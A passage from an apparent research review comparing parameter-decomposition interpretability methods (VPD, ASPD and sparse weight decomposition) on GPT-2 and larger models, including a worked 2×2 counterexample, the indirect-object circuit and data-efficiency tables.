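On GPT-2, this brings VPD level with the transcoder's 0.54, which agrees with what the VPD team found on its own model. Plain VPD stays close to chance on the larger models. With the local loss added, it reaches 0.38 on Gemma, clearly better than the transcoder's 0.29 but well below ASPD's 0.62. The Gemma result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that neither version could produce interpretable pieces on the larger models.

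These scores all come from decomposing one matrix at a time. VPD was designed to mask many matrices together, and Cao and colleagues give settings for running it on all of GPT-2 small but no scores for that run. The editing result also conflicts with the edits that *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* and the VPD team made on the 67-million-parameter model, some of which worked well. Those edits changed predictions, whereas this test counts changes in autoencoder features, which VPD is not designed to match.

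In a second trial, Yan and colleagues ran VPD on one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small for up to 1.64 billion tokens, and its loss never came within 0.001 of the other methods' losses. Such a narrow tolerance is hard to meet because VPD allows some loss in order to use fewer subcomponents. But VPD also had the largest error of all the methods in reproducing the matrix's own output. When they replaced its main training goal with matching that output, it met the tolerance after about 4 million tokens.

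Two teams have found that training on final predictions works poorly for a single matrix in a pretrained model. This is evidence against the claim that VPD is nearly ready for use at scale, at least by people who didn't develop it. The results don't show whether its developers could make it work on every matrix of such a model at once.

It is also unclear which part of VPD fails. Adding a local loss didn't close the gap to ASPD, and neither did separately removing the terms for matching the weights and for surviving ablation. ASPD and the transcoder also differ from VPD in that both choose pieces with a simple encoder that works on one token, and both fix the average number of active pieces.

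### What ASPD gives up

ASPD has no term that makes the pieces add up to the original weights, and it never tests what happens when unneeded pieces stay on. The 2×2 matrix from the start shows what can go wrong. Suppose the only inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder has a feature for each. Then three pieces are enough to reproduce every output with just one piece active at a time:

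| Input | Correct output | Piece reads from | Piece writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |

This is a perfect result by ASPD's standards. But the pieces add up to the wrong matrix:

```
| 3.5  2.5 |                 | 2  1 |
| 2.5  3.5 |   instead of    | 1  2 |
```

With all three switched on, the input (1, 1) gives (6, 6), twice the correct output.

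The error matters when someone edits the model. Deleting the third piece from the original weights removes the response to (1, 1), as intended, but it also changes the output for (1, 0) from (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5), although the piece is switched off on that input. The encoder's switches exist only in the decomposition, so subtracting a piece from the original weights removes it for every token. VPD's masks would have exposed this error during training, because switching the third piece on or off changes the output for (1, 0).

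The editing test of Cao and colleagues could miss such damage because they measured changes only on tokens where at least one of the target features was present. In this example, they would have checked (1, 1) but not (1, 0). They also didn't measure how well the model predicts text with only the active pieces in place, so their results can't be compared with VPD's losses on its own model.

They left out both requirements because of experiments on the transcoder. Adding a term for random ablation lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. Requiring the pieces to match the weights did less damage, and on GPT-2 it raised the meaning match from 0.94 to 1.14. The ablation term may simply make training harder, or the transcoder's pieces may have been coherent only because each could depend on the others being off, like the third piece above. A high intruder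 score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Cao and colleagues still believe the ablation term is valuable, because it should make pieces safe to edit in any combination and prevent feature splitting. They doubt whether such independent pieces can be found in practice, and leave the question to future work. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights is a weak constraint on its own, but without it, subtracting a piece may not remove anything the model was using.

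### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Cao and colleagues also ran ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, though each matrix's decomposition still had to match only that matrix's output. About 2,304 of the 442,368 pieces were active per token, compared with 205 for VPD on a smaller model.

They used the result to study a well-known example. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022 which attention heads produce this answer. ASPD adds the pieces inside those heads (head 4.11 is head 11 of layer 4):

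| Head | What it does | Pieces involved |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | At "went", attends to the "John" just before it | Reads names and writes "follows a name" |
| 3.0 | At the second "John", attends to the first | Reads "John" and writes "repeated name" |
| 5.5 | At the second "John", attends to "went" | Matches names with tokens that follow a name |
| 8.6 | At the last "to", attends to the second "John" | Matches prepositions with names, especially repeated ones |
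| 9.6 | At the last "to", attends to "Mary" and favors her name | Reads "woman" and writes "a female name comes next" |
| 11.10 | Also attends to "Mary", but works against her name | Reads female pronouns and names and suppresses female pronouns |

Head 8.6 receives the signals from heads 3.0 and 5.5 that "John" is a repeat. It then steers the later heads away from him.

The best evidence comes from deleting pieces from the model's original query and key matrices. In head 5.5, removing one query piece and one key piece eliminated the attention from the second "John" to "went". A similar deletion in head 8.6 greatly weakened its attention to the second "John". These edits show that the pieces direct attention on this prompt. The researchers only used gradients to estimate the effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John".

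They also tested some pieces on artificial text. In one test, they repeated a sequence of 60 random tokens and looked for pieces that fire much more strongly on the second copy. A piece they had linked to induction in head 5.5 was among the top five for that head. This test can't separate induction from detecting a repeated token, since a piece doing either would fire throughout the second copy. Their other test, which shuffles the second copy, isolates repetition better.

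ASPD's training used no labels, but the researchers used earlier work on this circuit to choose the heads and token positions where they looked for pieces. The trial is therefore a good check on whether the pieces can describe a known mechanism in more detail, but a weak test of whether they could reveal an unknown one.

The extra detail also doesn't fully explain the model's answer. The decomposition has no piece specific to "Mary", so it describes head 9.6 as favoring a female name over a male one. That preference would distinguish Mary from John but not from Anna. The researchers acknowledge that several pieces are too broad and suggest that more pieces per matrix might help. They didn't test a prompt with three different names.

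The labels also describe only when a piece is active. The query, key and value matrices in each layer share an encoder, so piece 1178 of head 3.0's layer is active on the same tokens in all three matrices, and the label "John" applies to each of the three pieces. Finding out what each one does with "John" requires examining its weights or deleting it.

Two pairs of pieces that are among the largest contributors to head 4.11's attention fire on every token of the prompt except the first. They resemble the almost constantly active query and key that VPD found for previous-token attention. However, deleting the pieces specific to names had a larger effect on attention from "went" to "John" than deleting these pairs.

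### Sparse weight decomposition

SWD looks for a different kind of sparsity. VPD and ASPD use few pieces per token, but each piece can connect to every input and output of the matrix. Yan and colleagues instead limit the connections. They approximate a matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros:

```
| 2  0  2 |     | 2  0 |     | 1  0  1 |
| 0  3  0 |  =  | 0  3 |  ×  | 0  1  0 |
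| 1  0  1 |     | 1  0 |
```

Each row of W stands for an input and each column for an output. A column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which is still a rank-one piece. The first unit here reads inputs 1 and 3 and writes to outputs 1 and 3, while the second connects input 2 to output 2.

The researchers first decide how many nonzero entries A and B may have in total. They then hold B fixed, solve for A, keep only A's largest entries, and repeat with the roles reversed. The method comes from work on compressing models. By default, it fits A and B to match the matrix's output on a small sample of text, so the limited number of nonzero entries is used for inputs the model actually receives. Another version uses no text and matches the weights directly.

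If the decomposition of a GPT-2 MLP matrix has half as many nonzero entries as the original, each of the 768 units has 1,536 connections on average. With a quarter as many entries, the average is 768. An ordinary rank-one piece has 3,840 connections.

These are the results for one MLP matrix in each of three models, with half as many entries as the original:

| Model | Text used by SWD | Rise in loss with SWD | Text used by transcoders | Text used by VPD with a local goal |
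|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 tokens | 0.0009 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 tokens | 0.0007 | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 tokens | −0.0004 | 67 to 134 million | 200 million |

SWD uses much less data on every model tested. That saving doesn't directly measure computing time, because SWD solves a large optimization problem on its small sample. The tiny change in loss on the 27-billion-parameter model is also less impressive because the rest of the model was untouched.

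SWD has no causal importances, and every unit is active on every token. To find the units behind a task, such as the indirect-object task, the researchers rank the units by their estimated effect on the answer. They keep the top few and replace the activity of the rest with its average. They also do the reverse, replacing the top units' activity and keeping the rest, to see how much of the task the top units account for.

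SWD usually needed far fewer connections than the transcoders to get the same result. One task requires GPT-2 to complete a range of years with a later year. In a variant of the test that set the other units to zero, the sparser version of SWD needed 12,303 connections to retain full performance, and the smaller transcoder needed 184,320. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 connections, so the transcoder used 48 features. SWD used roughly 16 units, if they had the average number of connections. That is about a third as many units, each with about a fifth as many connections, so the sparsity of the units accounts for more of the 15-fold difference than their smaller number.

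The sparser version did have a higher loss, 0.008 above the original model's. When the researchers used the transcoder to replace a whole MLP, as it was designed to do, the results were mixed.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, using replacements with 26.8 million nonzero entries in total. Together, the small errors raised the loss to 3.90. Training the nonzero values on another 16.4 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. A model of the same size, trained from scratch to have sparse weights, reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens, though it was only a little over halfway through its training schedule.

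That extra training optimizes the model to predict the text, not to match the original GPT-2. The new values can end up compensating for each other's errors, as transcoders do when trained together. A circuit in the retrained model therefore isn't necessarily a circuit in GPT-2.

### What an SWD unit represents

Yan and colleagues don't assume that a unit has a single meaning, works independently of the others, or belongs to the only correct decomposition. They describe the circuits as specific to a task and a testing procedure. Different text, starting values or limits on the number of connections could give different units.

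They tried to label only six units, all of which matter for the task about years, by collecting the passages that activate each one most. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. But the passages came from just 2,048 tokens of encyclopedia text, and many describe lobsters, giving their lengths in centimeters and the years in which zoologists named them. Such a narrow sample could make many units look numerical.

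They also measured how much pairs of units in the first MLP matrix of layer 8 interact through the nonlinear function that follows, on a scale where 0 means that the two effects add up. The median for 8,128 pairs was 0.09 and the highest value was 0.22, so the interactions are moderate and widespread. A unit's effects can therefore depend on which other units are present, and SWD has nothing like VPD's free ablation to discourage this during training.

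SWD's units can be tied only loosely to the weights. With a quarter of the original number of entries, the product in the version that uses no text differs from the original matrix by 37% of the matrix's size. The version fitted to text differs by 42% but predicts text better. SWD has no remainder to hold what is missing, so no circuit includes anything the model does with that part of the matrix.
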